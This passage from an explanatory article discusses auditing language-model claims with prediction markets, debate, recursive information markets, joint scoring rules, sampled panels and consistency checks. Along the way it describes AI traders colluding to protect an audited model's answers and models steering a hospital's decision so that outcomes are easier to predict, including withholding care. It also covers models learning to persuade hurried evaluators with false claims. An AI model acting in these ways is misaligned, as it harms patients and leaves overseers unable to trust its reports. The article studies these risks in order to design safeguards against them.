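Rohin Shah raised a different objection in a comment on the post. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the person can check only one addition at a time. In a debate, the two sides can keep narrowing their disagreement to one half of the list, so they can find the error in about ten steps. The person in Hubinger's market has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, and would need to see about a thousand additions. Hubinger replied that an argument could cite the market maker's own predictions for the two halves. This works for sums, because the halves keep getting smaller until the person can check them. On other questions, two wrong predictions could support each other.

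### Early tests

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes built a toy version of the proposal without its training steps. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) then ran complete exchanges with 16 models on five sets of questions with known answers. The same model played both roles, and no person took part. An exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three predictions were within 20 percentage points of each other. The table shows, for some of the models, how many percentage points more accurate the market maker's final answers were than its first.

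| Model | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS (justice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +2.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.7 | +14.7 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | +5.7 | +6.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | +17.0 | +1.2 | −1.6 |

Across the models and question sets, accuracy rose in 58 cases and fell in 22. The method helped the Qwen models most and did little for GPT-4.1 or OpenAI's two open models. Gho and colleagues report that it was up to 8% more accurate than debate.

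The experiment provides little evidence about Hubinger's incentives. The trader was instructed to shift the prediction but wasn't trained with a reward for succeeding, and its arguments may have helped only because they gave the model another attempt. A fair comparison would give the model the same number of extra attempts without a trader. Gho and colleagues also assume that both sides act in good faith, so they didn't test the case that matters most for safety, in which a trader has learned to win with false arguments.

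Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested whether betting helps models judge other models. Three models predicted whether six others would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In half the runs, the predictors also bet a fictional currency, LLMCoin, at even odds. Their predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

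The size of the bets was more informative. The models were right on 74% of bets of up to 1,000 coins and 99% of bets of at least 40,000, although only 170 of the 5,400 bets were that large. An auditor could use bet size to decide which judgments to trust. However, the comparison runs recorded only yes or no, so Todasco's experiment doesn't show that betting reveals more than asking for a probability would.

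The task was also easier than it looks. Four of the six answering models got at least 90% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Always predicting that the strong four would be right and the weak two wrong would have been correct 86% of the time. The betting models improved from 75% to 87% over four rounds, but this may mostly be because they learned which models were weak. A real audit would have to distinguish true claims from false ones made by the same model.

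### Checking the arguments as well as the answer

A trader who sells information can mislead a buyer without saying anything false. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises the buyer's estimate to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%. On the buyer's own logarithmic score, the fact alone appears to be worth 0.31, while the fact and the context together appear to be worth 0.04. A seller whose pay depends on the buyer's judgment will leave out the context.

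The Recursive Inspection Protocol lets the buyer get advice before paying. The buyer's language model reads the information on offer and can buy more from the market to help it judge whether the original information is worth buying. It can repeat this down to a fixed depth. Everything it buys along the way stays available for the final decision, because a fact bought to check a seller may also change the answer. For example, someone who learns that raw legumes are toxic might decide to eat rice, but would change their mind on learning that boiling removes the toxins.

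Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that an ideally rational buyer who has not yet seen any offers would do at least as well on average with this protocol as with any other that uses only purchased information. They have built a working server for such a market.

For training, they propose a scheme that extends Hubinger's beyond yes/no questions. Copies of a model take turns adding information until no copy can raise its expected reward by adding more. A person then uses everything now known to judge how much each contribution improved the decision, and the copies are rewarded accordingly. In equilibrium, the first copy offers information that no later copy would gain by challenging, and the others add nothing.

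Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a counterexample in which the first copy won't offer the correct answer, because a refutation is easy to produce and answering it takes more effort than the correct answer is worth. Many true claims in medicine or statistics have this problem, since a sceptical one-line objection might take several pages to answer. They hope to show that the damage is no greater than the effort of defending the right answer, but they haven't proved this or tested the scheme on trained models.

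### When the traders are models too

AI traders that need only $0.20 of research per claim would let the auditor reduce *b* from about 5,200 to 52. But they may share many of the audited model's errors. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claims are false, and the traders detect only 200 of them and price the other 300 highly. The panel's sample of 200 will include about six of those 300. The auditor can then estimate that about 3% of the highly priced claims are false, but can't tell which ones. A developer who used these prices as rewards would train the model to repeat all 300.

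Unlike a self-resolving market, this one would pay a specialist who knew the price was wrong. But she would expect to earn only about $3 for moving the price of a false claim from 0.95 to 0.05, because the panel would probably never judge that claim. The auditor could run the AI market first and then reopen a few hundred important claims with a larger subsidy, to give human experts a reason to take part.

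Corrupting the audit would be just as cheap. If no other trader responds, pushing a false claim's price from 0.50 to 0.95 costs an expected $2.39 in the version for AI traders, compared with $239 in the version for human traders. A trader built from the audited model might do this without a bribe if training had given both copies a tendency to protect each other's answers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that a fixed group of copies could collude in their scheme. They rely on the chance that another copy will join and expose the collusion, but this is weak protection if the newcomer has the same tendency. Using traders from competing developers would be safer, as would hiding which model made each claim.

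Live exchanges may have a similar problem. Polymarket's public records identify wallets but don't show whether a person or a program controls them, so it is hard to know how much of the trading comes from AI agents. If the share is large, a developer that trains a model on those prices is partly training it on other models' forecasts.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A model rewarded for accuracy can also gain by making events easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of one type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the model predicts 90%, they get the care and the prediction is far too high. The model scores best by predicting exactly 70%, which denies them the care. Its expected squared error is then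 0.13, whereas any higher prediction gives an expected squared error of at least 0.41.

Asking for separate predictions with and without care doesn't solve the problem. If the model honestly predicts a 20% risk with care and a 90% risk without it, the hospital provides the care and the model's expected error is 0.16. If the model instead falsely predicts a risk above 90% with care, the hospital withholds the care, and the model's honest prediction of 90% without care has an expected error of 0.09.

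Hudson proposes using at least two models and scoring each relative to the others. With two models, each receives its own score minus the other's. An easily predicted outcome would raise both scores equally, so neither model gains by steering the hospital toward it. Hudson proves that the hospital can then choose the best action if all the models have the same information. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained this way didn't learn to manipulate the decision. The method also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

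A subsidised prediction market doesn't have this protection, because the traders can gain as a group at the operator's expense. With *b* = 100, they earn nothing in total if the price stays at 0.50, but up to $69 if they can make the outcome certain. An AI trader that can send emails, place orders or edit web pages might manage that. An AI trader that supplies evidence to the panel could steer the panel toward whichever verdict is easiest to predict. Hudson's scoring removes the reward for doing either, but it wouldn't stop a model that preferred a particular outcome for other reasons.

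### Panels that believe the model

Training could also teach the model to fool the panel. A model rewarded for predicted verdicts may learn to make claims that are hard to refute in the time the panel has, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to persuade hurried evaluators. Traders would then correctly predict that the panel would uphold those claims.

A second panel could investigate a few of the 200 sampled claims for much longer, to estimate how often the first panel is wrong. Investigating 20 claims at $5,000 each would cost $100,000. If the first panel is wrong about 10% of the time, the second will probably find about two mistakes, which is enough to raise concern but too few for a precise estimate. The second panel should include someone paid to attack each claim, and the developer should keep the panel's verdicts out of training so that they remain an independent check.

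### Cheaper checks

An auditor who wants to know only how often a model is wrong can have the panel judge a random sample of its claims, without a market. If the panel judges 200 claims and finds that 5% are false, the model's actual error rate is probably between about 2% and 9%. At $100 per verdict, this costs $20,000, the same as the panel costs in the market design.

Cheap AI labels can make the estimate more precise. *AutoEval Done Right* uses a small set of human labels to correct the bias in a large set of AI labels. Suppose an AI grader marks 8% of all 10,000 claims as false. On the 200 claims that the panel also judged, the AI marks 9% as false and the panel marks 6%. The AI's rate is three points too high on those claims, so the corrected overall estimate is 5%. This corrects the overall rate but can't show which of the AI's individual labels are wrong. Market prices could replace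 the AI labels, but they would have to be accurate enough to justify their cost.

Another method is to look for contradictions, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of related events and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning at those odds. In one case, a model gave a 40% probability that a stock return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the next, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. Since the first two add up to 78.33%, a bettor could buy a bet on each range, sell the combined bet, and make a certain profit of about 1.1% of the total stake.

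The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the stake for the most consistent model and 20% for the least. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. With one model, irrelevant remarks such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%" made the guaranteed profit several times larger.

Consistency checks require little more than asking the questions, and they work on events that won't resolve for years. But they can't detect an error that a model makes consistently. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. They also found that asking one model about all 14 related events at once nearly eliminated its contradictions. An auditor should therefore ask each question in a separate session, so that the model can't adjust its answers to match. Andrews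 and Sarkar suggest using coherence as a training reward too, but rewarding coherence alone would reward a consistent falsehood as much as the truth.

For mathematics, a proof checker is better than a panel or a market. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program verifies every step. Traders can't improve on the result, which holds even if the model was trying to deceive someone. The auditor still has to check that the formal statement matches what the model told the user. A model might prove a theorem for prime numbers but tell the user that it holds for all whole numbers.
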